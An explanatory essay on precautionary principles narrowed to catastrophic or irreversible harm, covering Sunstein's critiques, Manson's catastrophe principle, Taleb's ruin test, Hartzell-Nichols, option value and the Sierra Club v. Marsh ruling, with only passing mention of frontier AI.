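# Precautionary Principles Limited to Catastrophic or Irreversible Harm, and What They Imply for Frontier AI

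## What is the precautionary principle, and why do critics reject its strong form?

A precautionary principle is a rule about when to act against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. Its everyday form is "better safe than sorry". From the mid-1970s, German environmental policy was based on an early version, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and by 2003 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted variations in at least fourteen international documents in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Supporters usually point to past failures. For example, regulators disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because the link was unproven, and by the time it was proved, much of the damage could no longer be prevented, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

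The precautionary principle has no agreed wording, and its versions range from a claim that hardly anyone would dispute to a rule that no activity could satisfy. The version one holds determines whether the principle would rule out training frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

### Harm, evidence and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts, an analysis that Turner and Hartzell built on in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). The damage condition specifies what kind of harm matters and how bad it must be. The knowledge condition specifies how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and the harm. The remedy is the action required when a case meets both conditions, which can range from funding research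 into alternatives to ending the activity.

The two best-known statements of the principle differ greatly in their damage condition, knowledge condition and remedy. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) sets a demanding damage condition, requiring "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Its knowledge condition is loose, since a lack of full scientific certainty does not count as a reason for delay. The remedy is modest, limited to "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

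Six years later, around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference venue in Wisconsin, and drew up a statement. *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) published it with a commentary. The Wingspread statement calls for precaution against any threat of harm to human health or the environment, serious or not. Its knowledge condition is about as loose as Rio's, but its remedy goes much further and does not take cost into account. People should take precautionary measures, the proponent of the activity carries the burden of proof, and the decision must be open and democratic and must consider alternatives, including not going ahead.

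The Rio principle does not oblige anyone to act. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company that takes no precautions still complies with it, provided the company does not give scientific uncertainty as its reason. This is why writers on the subject call Rio's version weak and Wingspread's strong.

Sunstein regards the weak version as a truism, arguing that no rational society waits for unambiguous evidence of harm. He may be right, but some people do ask for such evidence. In a poll he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel also uses the weak version to rule out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever people are uncertain. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so the weak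 principle is a reason not to rely on it where nobody has any.

There are gradations between weak and strong. Sunstein borrows a scheme from the law professor Richard Stewart, who distinguished four rules:

- Uncertainty about a substantial harm must not block regulation.
- Regulators must add a margin of safety, that is, protection beyond what the best estimate of the danger requires.
- Anyone running a doubtful activity must use the best available technology, unless they can show that it poses no appreciable risk.
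- Regulators must prohibit a doubtful activity, unless its backers can show the same.

From here on, "strong precaution" means the rule that regulators must restrict an activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows it to be safe. This is close to the prohibitory rule.

### Dangers on every side

Sunstein (2002) argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* that strong precaution gives no direction at all, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. This differs from the more obvious complaint that strong precaution costs too much. The version he criticized calls for regulation of any possible danger to health, safety or the environment that passes a minimal test of scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

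DDT, for example, is a cheap insecticide that harms wildlife but also kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Strong precaution seems to require a ban, since nobody can show that spraying is safe. But in some poor countries DDT is the cheapest and most effective way to fight malaria, and a ban there could lead to many deaths. Nobody can show that the ban is safe either, so strong precaution also forbids the ban. A partial ban carries some of both dangers and fails the same test. Sunstein concludes that a ban is probably justified in rich countries but likely to do harm in at least some poor ones. He reaches this conclusion by comparing the dangers on each side, which strong precaution does not tell regulators to do.

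Other precautions can also do harm, as in the DDT case. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs but also withholds good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Even the expense of a regulation can do harm, because it leaves people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Around 2001, the US government was deciding whether to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year or more than 100. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one additional death ranged from $7 million to $50 million. At $200 million a year, that implies between about 4 and 29 deaths a year. One careful study's estimate of $15 million implies about 13.

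Sunstein endorses none of these figures, and the link between regulatory cost and mortality is disputed. This hardly affects the objection, because anyone who accepts speculative evidence that arsenic is harmful must also accept speculative evidence that the arsenic rule is.

Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people find that the principle guides them, even if it is empty. People feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry about whatever comes easily to mind (plane crashes more than heat waves). So they apply the principle to the one danger they see, and never to the measures meant to prevent it.

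One reply from defenders is that Sunstein attacks a straw man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that most formulations mention severe dangers, and that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are seldom equal. This reply is fair if Sunstein's objection assumes a rule triggered by any danger. It helps less with DDT, because malaria is plainly a severe danger, and a rule that considers which danger is greater has already moved some way from strong precaution.

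Other replies try to exclude a precaution's side effects from the decision. Steel defends precaution but rejects these replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The philosopher Per Sandin had suggested that a precaution is always against some particular danger. On this view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is guarding against infection, and resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel sees no reason to ignore a plausible and significant harm when making the decision, and thinks the suggestion helps the critics' case. Some writers argue instead that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But regulating is itself a government action, so that idea, if anything, counts against regulating.

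A minimum standard of evidence does not remove the contradiction either. It filters out far-fetched dangers, but Steel observes that the contradiction returns whenever the side effects of the precaution meet the same standard. Malaria would meet almost any standard. Steel looks for a solution in proportionality, the idea that the response should fit the size of the danger, but admits that the usual statements of it are too vague to resolve the contradiction. Strong precaution therefore needs a way to weigh one danger against another, which its own terms do not provide.

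### A catastrophe that is merely possible

Limiting the principle to the worst harms should make contradictions rarer, because fewer precautions risk catastrophe than risk harm of any kind. But Manson's 2002 paper shows that the simplest version of this limit does not eliminate them.

Manson considered a "catastrophe principle", in which the damage condition is catastrophe and the knowledge condition is bare possibility, so it applies to any activity that could, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe. As Turner and Hartzell explain, he compared it with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that the mere possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The standard objection to the wager is that other gods are possible too. For all anyone knows, there is a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of prudence. Belief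 and disbelief could then both be punished, so the wager gives no reason to choose either.

The same reasoning applies to the catastrophe principle. Suppose that a new crop could, for all anyone knows, destroy an ecosystem on which millions of people depend. The principle would require a ban. But for all anyone knows, the ban could lead to famine, the famine to war, and the war to something worse than the crop would have done. The principle requires no evidence for either story. Someone could tell a story like the second about any precaution, so the principle also rules out every precaution it recommends.

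Sunstein's argument requires an actual trade-off, such as DDT against malaria, while Manson's requires only an imagined one. But Manson's argument depends entirely on the weak knowledge condition, and an obvious fix is to require some evidence.

Turner and Hartzell accept Manson's objection but argue that repairing the principle with a stricter knowledge condition creates new problems. Suppose the principle applies only when there is preliminary evidence that the activity will cause the effect, and some reason to think the effect would be quite harmful. The more evidence this condition requires, the less the principle covers the cases of scientific uncertainty it was meant for. If it requires little evidence, the principle applies when people know too little about causes to tell which precaution would work. They would have little basis for choosing between abstaining from the activity, reducing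 the chance of harm, limiting the damage and arranging to repair it afterwards. Adding that measures should be "cost-effective", as at Rio, brings back the calculation that precaution was supposed to replace.

They conclude that the principle sounds plausible only because it is vague. It may serve as a symbol for people who care about the environment and distrust cost-benefit analysis, but it fails both as a moral principle and as a decision rule.

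I think is not the only way to read the evidence for that conclusion, though, and smoking is a good test.

Much evidence shows more than a bare possibility of harm but less than an established cause. Raffensperger and colleagues recall that many people had seen enough evidence to quit smoking long before scientists conclusively showed that it causes lung cancer. These people also had no trouble identifying the right precaution. Turner and Hartzell do establish that anyone who proposes a precautionary principle needs to explain its plausibility threshold, the minimum credibility a feared outcome must have before the principle applies.

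### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Lack of scientific certainty" covers several different states of knowledge, and decision theorists keep them apart.

**Risk**, in the technical sense, means that people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between a certain loss of $20 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. Most people would rather pay the $20, even though the gamble's expected loss is only $19.80, and they buy insurance for much the same reason.

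**Knightian uncertainty**, named after the economist Frank Knight, is a situation in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying. Some scientists think adding iron acetate to the water will save it, others think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die regardless. Nobody can say how likely each opinion is to be right. In such cases, some writers use the maximin rule, which needs no probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

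**Bounded uncertainty** lies between the two, because people know only that a probability falls within some range. Imagine an urn of 100 balls, of which at least 10 and at most 40 are red. Someone who will lose $100 on drawing a red ball knows only that the expected loss is between $10 and $40. The encyclopedia's entry classes both this case and the lake as uncertainty, although people can calculate bounds on the expected loss only for the urn.

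**Ignorance** means not knowing all the possible outcomes. When manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, nobody knew that these chemicals could damage the ozone layer.

Under risk, the standard method in decision theory is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Under bounded uncertainty, the sum has no single answer, and under Knightian uncertainty or ignorance, it cannot be calculated at all. Precautionary principles are one proposal for how to decide when the standard method doesn't work.

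### Two ways to narrow the principle

Sunstein still saw a place for precaution. Even in the 2002 article, he allowed that advocates of the precautionary principle might defend action on global warming by arguing that the dangers of warming far exceed those of cutting emissions. That would be a sensible revision of the principle, with regulators paying careful attention to low-probability catastrophes and weighing the dangers on all sides.

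The Rio phrase "serious or irreversible" contains two possible limits, severity and irreversibility, and *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) develops a separate principle from each. The catastrophic-harm principle applies only to extremely bad outcomes and supports special precautions against the worst case. The irreversible-harm principle supports giving something up now to keep open the choice of preventing a lasting harm until more is known. A harm can meet one limit without meeting the other. The extinction of an obscure beetle is permanent but not catastrophic, and an economic depression can ruin millions of people and still end.

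These narrowed principles start with an advantage over strong precaution, because most precautions don't themselves threaten catastrophe or irreversible harm, though some do. Manson's objection was already aimed at a principle limited to catastrophes, so limiting severity cannot answer it without a plausibility threshold as well. When either choice carries a credible risk of catastrophe, even a narrowed principle needs a way to compare the risks.

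## What does a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes say?

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* replaces the precautionary principle with three proposals. Two have little to do with precaution: close attention to costs and benefits, and "libertarian paternalism", which means steering people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The third is a catastrophic-harm principle, which he called the Anti-Catastrophe Principle and reserved for the most serious dangers.

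A precautionary principle limited to catastrophes applies when an outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign a probability to it. Sunstein (2005) introduces the idea in the chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, where he writes that regulators in that position "might well do best to follow maximin", which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. His example is global warming. One reason for aggressive action, if it is justified, is that the worst scenarios are potentially catastrophic and we cannot tell from existing science how likely they are.

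The Anti-Catastrophe Principle does not apply to a catastrophe with known odds, however bad it would be. If astronomers calculated that an asteroid had a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, regulators would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. That is fine if they do the calculation properly, but a year later Sunstein argued that people often fail to do so.

### Three strengths

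In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein extended the principle to catastrophes with known odds, renamed it the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle and offered three versions. Under the weakest, regulators count a catastrophe at its full expected value, even if it is very unlikely. A stronger version adds a premium to that value because the outcome would be catastrophic. Under the strongest, which is for use under Knightian uncertainty, regulators remove the worst case, as they would under the Anti-Catastrophe Principle.

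He compares three problems:

- a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die
- an even chance that 400 people will die
- a certainty that 200 people will die

Multiplying deaths by probability gives an expected loss of 200 lives for each problem. If regulators will spend up to $6 million to prevent one expected death, they should spend up to $1.2 billion on each.

The weakest version is just cost-benefit analysis, so it adds nothing to decision theory. Sunstein argues that it is still worth stating as a principle because people do not reason this way about remote disasters.

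People who put the remote disaster last may understand the arithmetic and still prefer to be sure of saving somebody. Spending $1.2 billion on the first problem would have a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone, while spending it on the third would certainly save 200 people.

The premium in the second version has two justifications. One is that 200 million deaths in a single disaster may be much worse than a million separate accidents that kill 200 people each. If all the victims were American, the disaster would kill about two-thirds of the country's 2006 population. Hospitals, food supplies and government would probably fail, and many survivors would die or live much worse lives. An accident that kills 200 leaves those systems in place to help the survivors. If these further effects make the large disaster five times as bad as the death toll alone, the expected loss is equivalent to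 1,000 lives and the spending limit rises to $6 billion.

Strictly speaking, though, that is a more complete estimate of the loss, not a premium on top of it. The other justification is that people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a very bad outcome, as they do when they buy insurance. Neither argument determines how large the premium should be. A regulator who wanted to spend $2 billion on the first problem could appeal to the same principle as one who wanted to spend $20 billion.

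Under Knightian uncertainty, scientists can describe the three disasters but cannot say how likely any of them is, so nobody can calculate that each justifies spending $1.2 billion. Under the maximin rule, the government would focus on the disaster that could kill 200 million people, with no limit on what it spends. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves, so he qualifies the principle.

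Partial knowledge of the odds can restore a limit on spending. If scientists know that the chance of the first disaster is between one in ten million and one in 100,000, the expected loss is between 20 and 2,000 lives, which would justify spending between $120 million and $12 billion. That range is too wide to settle a budget, but it rules out spending a trillion dollars unless the premium is enormous. The limit therefore depends on whether people have a rough idea of the odds or none at all. A later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that people may have no idea of the odds for some of the problems raised by AI.

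### Costs now, benefits later

There is also a political argument for the principle. Sunstein (2006) pointed out in a companion article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, that precautions often cost money immediately, while their benefits may not arrive until the distant future. Politicians therefore have a motive to delay even when delay is unjustified. Climate change is the obvious case, since voters pay for emission cuts today and many of those who benefit are not yet born. A standing principle in favor of precaution would counteract that motive.

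How much weight this deserves depends on the danger. Sunstein also applies the principle to terrorism, but politicians are rarely slow to act after a terrorist attack. His earlier work described how vivid events lead people to overestimate a danger, and *Laws of Fear* covers both excessive and insufficient public fear. If the principle is meant to correct a bias, it should be strongest for slow or unfamiliar dangers with no recent disaster to bring them to mind. Adding a premium to a danger that already frightens everyone could make the error worse.

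### How many deaths make a catastrophe

For Sunstein, a catastrophe means at least hundreds of thousands of deaths. Researchers who study threats to the whole world usually use a much higher threshold. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a chapter on climate engineering, defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill 10 to 25 percent of the world's population and disrupt at least one critical global system. In a population of about eight billion, that is 800 million to two billion deaths, thousands of times Sunstein's minimum. An AI model that helped a terrorist kill half a million people would have contributed to a catastrophe by Sunstein's definition but not by the chapter's.

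A low threshold for catastrophe covers more of the disasters that people want to prevent, but it also covers more of the harms that precautions cause. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so a worldwide ban on DDT that made malaria much worse could itself qualify as a catastrophe. The narrower principle would then face the same conflict that defeated strong precaution.

A death count also leaves out how quickly the deaths occur. Heart attacks kill millions of people every year, far more than Sunstein's hundreds of thousands, but hospitals, governments and families are used to this and continue to function. The argument that mass death destroys the institutions survivors depend on applies only when the deaths happen close together in time. Sunstein's number is therefore a rough guide to when his reasons for a premium apply.

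### Precaution only against ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, instead focus on whether a system could recover. They let precaution decide a question only when the possible harm is systemic and could end in "total irreversible ruin", such as human extinction. In those cases, anyone proposing an activity must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For lesser harms, precaution is one consideration among others. For example, smokers who saw the early evidence about cigarettes could weigh that evidence against what they gained from smoking.

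The test depends on how harm spreads. When events are independent and local, no single one adds much to the total. One day could not account for 99 percent of a year's heart attacks, for example. But if the parts of a system depend on one another, a single failure can spread and outweigh everything that came before it, as in the 2008 financial crisis. Data from the calm years since the 1980s had shown no sign of that crisis. Taleb and colleagues conclude that a good safety record is no evidence against ruin, and that analysts should study how the parts of a system are connected.

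By this test, genetically modified crops require severe limits, because harm from them could spread around the world, but nuclear energy does not, because its possible harm is more limited and better understood. In *Risky Business*, an essay based on the same paper, Read and Burnham say that the principle could be used to stop genetically modified organisms "certainly" and nuclear power "possibly". Read, who helped write the paper, therefore seems unsure whether the principle rules out nuclear power.

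Taleb and colleagues have two main arguments for treating ruin separately. The first is that even a small risk of ruin accumulates with repetition. If an activity has probability *p* of causing ruin each time, and people do it *n* times, the overall chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in ten thousand, this comes to about 63 percent after 10,000 repetitions and 99 percent after 46,000. Read and Burnham compare taking such a risk repeatedly to jumping off a two-storey building, which a person may well survive once but not many times.

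This argument fails if people stop taking the risk or if the risk shrinks fast enough. If each repetition were half as dangerous as the last, starting from one in ten thousand, the total chance of ruin would never exceed one in 5,000. Taleb and colleagues reply that any reasoning that justifies one small gamble will also justify the next. That is a fair warning about setting policy one decision at a time, but a government could instead limit the total risk it will ever accept and count each gamble against that limit. It could then allow some small risks without making ruin inevitable.

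Their second argument is that ruin is infinitely harmful, because they measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, and ruin is permanent. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of ruin.

If ruin were an infinite loss, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would have the same expected loss as a one-in-ten chance, so regulators would have no reason to deal with the larger risk first. Any precaution that might itself lead to ruin would also have an infinite expected loss, which is Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle again. Taleb and colleagues avoid some of this by treating certain risks as practically zero, since life on Earth has survived about three billion years of natural variation. That record helps with natural events but gives little evidence about new technologies or new precautions.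 The loss is also probably not infinite, because the Earth will not remain habitable forever. An enormous but finite loss would justify very expensive precautions and still allow people to compare one danger with another.

In practice, the rule requires people to drop any option that could end in ruin, or change it until it no longer could. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar rule from the philosopher Martin Peterson, which excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. Peterson's rule does not determine which of the remaining options to choose. If every option, including doing nothing, carries a tiny chance of disaster, it excludes them all.

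### When the precaution is itself a danger

The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols thinks people should write separate precautionary principles for particular kinds of threat instead of talking about "the" precautionary principle. Hers is the Catastrophic Precautionary Principle, which she uses in *A Climate of Risk* (2017) to argue for action on climate change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has eight conditions, which specify what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know before they act and which precautions are appropriate. It comes with a decision procedure in which people draw on all available sources of information, assess how likely the harmful outcomes are under different scenarios, list the possible precautions and how well each would work, and name who is responsible for carrying them out.

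Sunstein's strongest version and the ruin test both start from how bad the outcome could be. Hartzell-Nichols also restricts what may count as a precaution. In *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management* (2012), she applies this restriction to proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, such as by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. She argues that a form of this that threatens catastrophe cannot be an appropriate precaution against climate change, and she accepts research into it only under certain conditions.

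Suppose that unchecked warming could kill 50 million people. Spraying reflective particles into the atmosphere would prevent this but could disrupt the monsoon and kill 5 million. Nobody can say how likely either disaster is, and humanity would recover from either.

The three principles give different answers. Sunstein's strongest version favors spraying, subject to his qualifications, because the worst outcome of spraying is a tenth as bad as the worst outcome of doing nothing. Hartzell-Nichols's principle rules out spraying, assuming that five million deaths count as a catastrophe, and requires finding a safer precaution. For Taleb and colleagues, neither disaster amounts to ruin, so their principle does not apply and the government should weigh costs and benefits in the usual way.

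Some of the answers change if spraying could also lead to a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The particles do not stay up for long, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If a pandemic or a nuclear war stopped the flights, temperatures would quickly climb back towards where they would have been without spraying, while the survivors were still struggling with the first disaster. If that sequence could end in ruin, the test that Taleb and colleagues propose would forbid spraying unless someone showed with near-certainty that it was safe. Sunstein's version would now count against spraying too, provided that the worst warming could do was still to kill 50 million people. Hartzell-Nichols's answer would stay the same.

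Her restriction prevents people from risking one catastrophe to avert another, which is attractive when the estimates on both sides are little better than guesses. It is hardest to defend in the original example if it is too late for emission cuts to help. Refusing to spray would then leave 50 million people in danger to protect five million. Her argument does allow any form of spraying that does not threaten catastrophe, which might include a small, well-coordinated program.

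## What does a precautionary principle limited to irreversible harm say?

The irreversible-harm principle is based on option value, economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. People can sometimes calculate an option value, because it depends on what they expect to learn and what they would lose by waiting, whereas nobody could say how large Sunstein's premium for catastrophes should be.

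### The redwood forest

*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, 1972) used the clear-cutting of redwoods as an example of losing a whole environment. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. The officials do not yet know how much the forest will be worth to future visitors. If they keep it for now, they can still sell the timber once they find out. If they log it, learning its value later won't help them, because the forest will not grow back on any timescale that matters.

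Arrow and Fisher concluded that anyone assessing an irreversible decision should reduce its expected benefits to reflect the options it closes off. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes their essay as the most influential on the subject.

In the same year, Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions more often than they should. This is true even of risk-neutral planners, who would accept any gamble with a positive expected value.

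The OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis calls the idea "quasi-option value", which distinguishes it from an older use of "option value" for what people would pay to be able to visit a place someday.

Fisher later set out the conditions under which the reversible choice should get this extra weight. The future costs and benefits must be uncertain, people must have some prospect of learning more about them, and at least one choice must be irreversible. Sunstein's principle applies the same reasoning to regulation. Regulators who cannot tell how large or likely an irreversible loss is should be willing to pay something to stay flexible. Similarly, an investor might buy land that contains gold even when mining it would lose money, because the investor can start mining if costs fall.

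The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made this argument about climate change in 2004. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long that they accumulate while we wait for better evidence. Modest cuts now would therefore keep open the option of slowing the warming more cheaply later.

### What waiting is worth

Consider a project that yields 100 if it is harmless and loses 300 if it is harmful, and that nobody can undo once it starts. A year of study would reveal which it is. If the project turns out to be harmless, the delay will have cost 10. If it turns out to be harmful, its backers drop it and lose nothing. With a 20 percent chance of harm, the choices compare as follows:

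| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Study for a year first | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The study avoids an expected loss of 60 (20 percent of 300) for an expected cost of 8 (80 percent of 10), a net gain of 52 over starting now. Starting now would be equally good only if delay cost 75. An analyst who compared only starting now with never starting would approve the project, since starting now is the better of the two. An analyst who made the mistake Henry described would treat the project as sure to yield 20 and see no reason to study it.

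In general, let *p* be the probability of harm, *H* the size of the harm and *d* the cost of delay if the project is harmless. Waiting saves *pH* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*d*, so it is better than starting now whenever

*p* > *d* / (*d* + *H*).

In this example, the threshold is 10/310, or about 3.2 percent. The project's benefit of 100 does not appear in the formula because, if the project is harmless, people who wait still receive that benefit minus the cost of delay. Without any chance to learn, the project would be worth starting whenever the probability of harm was below 25 percent. Option value therefore changes the decision when the probability is between 3.2 and 25 percent. Under an ordinary analysis, the project would start immediately in that range, but it is better to study it first.

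A lower bound on the probability is enough to justify waiting, as long as it is above 3.2 percent. If scientists can say only that the probability is between 5 and 40 percent, waiting is better than starting now across the whole range. If they can say only that it is below 40 percent, the answer depends on where in that range it falls. Under Knightian uncertainty, with no bound at all, the formula gives no answer, and people would need another rule, such as maximin.

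The result also depends on how informative the study is. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that this kind of option value cannot exceed the value of the information people expect to gain, at least when the choice is between full development and none. Waiting a year without investigating the danger therefore has no option value. A mediocre study still has some option value, but if it caught only half of all harmful projects and never raised a false alarm, the threshold would rise from 3.2 to about 6.3 percent.

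Delay can also close off options. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, points out that people who put off an action may lose the chance to do anything like it. In the example, losing that chance would mean losing the whole benefit, so *d* would be 100 and the threshold 25 percent. Waiting would then be the same as refusing, and the case for waiting would be the ordinary case against the project.

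### Two meanings of "irreversible"

A precautionary principle limited to irreversible harm assumes that people can tell which decisions are irreversible. In one sense they all are, since time runs in one direction. Sunstein's example is a man who plays tennis instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. A principle that covered every such loss would apply to every decision, so "irreversible" needs a narrower meaning.

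Most people use "irreversible" for a serious change that lasts. In this sense, an effect is irreversible if restoring the earlier state is impossible or extremely difficult, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. People can replant some forests at great expense, but they cannot bring back anyone who died from air pollution. A permanent change also has to be serious to justify special precautions, which rules out losing a wisdom tooth or publishing the parameters of a weak AI model.

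Sunstein recognizes that this meaning makes the irreversible-harm principle largely redundant. If permanence matters only because it makes a bad harm worse, the principle becomes part of the catastrophic-harm principle, or of a similar principle for harms that are significant but not catastrophic.

In the economics of investment, a cost is irreversible if it cannot be recovered, even if it is small and harmless. A company cannot get back the money it spent on an advertising campaign if the product fails, but it can resell bonds. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* explains why this matters to companies. Most of their investments are sunk costs, but they can often postpone them until they know more about prices and demand.

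Sunstein bases his principle on the economic meaning of irreversibility, because it explains why keeping a choice open is worth paying for. The principle therefore considers more than how severe a harm is, but it also means that money spent on precautions can be as irreversible as the harm they prevent.

Sunstein also describes a moral idea that neither meaning captures. People who mourn the extinction of a species of tiger think that something unique and different in kind from any sum of money is gone; they are not regretting a lost option. They still don't value tigers infinitely, since they will pay only so much to save them. Sunstein admits that this idea gives regulators no particular rule to follow, though it may explain why they should not treat an extinction as just another cost.

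### Precautions are irreversible too

The main objection to the principle is that precautions, including regulation, can themselves cause irreversible losses. Sunstein acknowledged this in 2006. For example, replacing coal with nuclear power reduces one lasting danger and may create another. American judges who generally presumed in favor of halting harmful projects made an exception when the halt would itself do irreparable damage. Blocking a logging road, for instance, could prevent the removal of diseased trees and let an infection spread through national forests.

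Even a precaution with no side effects usually involves sunk costs. A power company, for example, cannot recover what it spends on pollution controls if the pollution turns out to be harmless. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) therefore models both sunk costs, which are a reason to delay a policy, and permanent damage, which is a reason to adopt it sooner.

An example shows how the same principle can support either course. A factory releases a chemical that has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it will eventually cause permanent damage valued at 300. A filter would stop the chemical but costs 40 and has no resale value. One year of study will show whether the chemical is harmful.

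Even if the odds, the eventual harm and the price of the filter stay the same, whether the company should wait depends on how fast the damage builds up. If only 30 of the damage happens in the first year, the company should wait. Installing the filter now costs 40 for certain, while waiting costs an expected 14, which is a 20 percent chance of suffering 30 in damage and then paying 40 for the filter. If all 300 of the damage happens in the first year, waiting costs an expected 60, so the company should install the filter immediately.

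Sunstein calls these two approaches "wait and learn" and "act, then learn". Economists have used option value to argue for both in climate policy. Posner recommended cutting emissions early, while others pointed out that investments in cutting emissions are irreversible too. In 2000, William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that a ten-year delay would cost very little. Thomas Schelling added that later generations would probably be richer, and asked why people today, who are relatively poor, should pay for their problems. By 2008, Sunstein had compared the likely size of the losses on each side and concluded that the irreversible losses from warming justified greater irreversible spending to prevent it.

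The objection shows that irreversibility doesn't always favor precaution, but it doesn't make the principle empty in the way strong precaution is. Option value gives a definite answer in both versions of the factory example. But calculating it requires estimates of the damage, the odds and the speed of learning, and regulators often turn to precaution because they lack such estimates.

The burden of staying flexible may also fall on the people least able to bear it. Genetically modified crops might do irreversible harm, for example, but Sunstein notes that poor countries are likely to gain the most from them. If rich countries delayed the crops to keep their own options open, the poor would bear part of the loss.

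### When flexibility is the problem

The argument so far assumes that people will use their future choices well. Ulysses expected to use his badly, so he had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens and want to steer towards them. Sunstein calls the benefit of giving up a choice in this way "precommitment value". Constitutions work partly by removing options from later governments, and a country may deter attacks by committing in advance to a response.

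A regulator who expects successors to give in to industry lobbying, or to think no further than the next election, may have good reason to bind them. In the redwood case, officials could put the forest under permanent legal protection. They would give up the chance to log it if the timber later proved more valuable than the recreation, but would protect it from a government that wanted to log it regardless of the evidence. Sunstein suggests that some people may value the ordinary precautionary principle as a commitment to environmental protection that is hard to abandon.

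Commitments can go wrong too. A permanent ban on logging, for example, might prevent foresters from stopping a disease. Whether to preserve flexibility therefore depends on whether later officials are more likely to learn something important or to decide badly.

### Half-built projects

A physically reversible project may be politically impossible to reverse. In the 1980s, the state of Maine wanted to build a six-berth cargo terminal on Sears Island, 940 acres of undeveloped land opposite an existing port. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the government to study the environmental effects before going ahead. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the study was inadequate. Among other things, the study had estimated that the terminal would require clearing 50 acres of wild land, but the correct figure was 124.

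The Sierra Club asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order halting the work until the court had decided the case. The court refused, reasoning that the harm was not irreparable because the state could remove the causeway to the island and restore the site if the Sierra Club won.

On appeal in *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, Judge Stephen Breyer (1989) rejected this reasoning, writing of the difficulty of stopping "a bureaucratic steam roller, once started". Officials are less likely to tear down a nearly completed project than one they have barely started. As construction went on, workers, suppliers and local officials would become more attached to the terminal, and new businesses on the island might lobby to keep the road. The causeway could still be removed, but removal would become less likely.

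NEPA made the problem worse because a court could order an agency to do a better study but normally could not order it to reach a different decision. Breyer contrasted this with an Alaskan land law that limited what agencies could decide as well as how they decided it. Under that law, a court could still force a change of plan after work had begun, so early momentum was less likely to cause irreparable harm. An enforceable power to stop a project later therefore reduces the need to stop it at the start.

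Breyer did not say that every faulty study justified an injunction. He sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider, and two months later that court halted the development, according to ELR's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989).

Sunstein thinks the ruling can rest either on the special value of an unspoiled island or on option value. The second reading applies more widely, because it covers any project that gains supporters as it grows. Brooks (2023) argues that judges should explicitly weigh option value when they decide on temporary orders, since these decisions differ from others in that the court will reconsider them. However, US law has no clear approach to irreparable harm. *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions* (Boudreaux, 2025) finds that courts still struggle to give the term meaning when they consider permanent injunctions.

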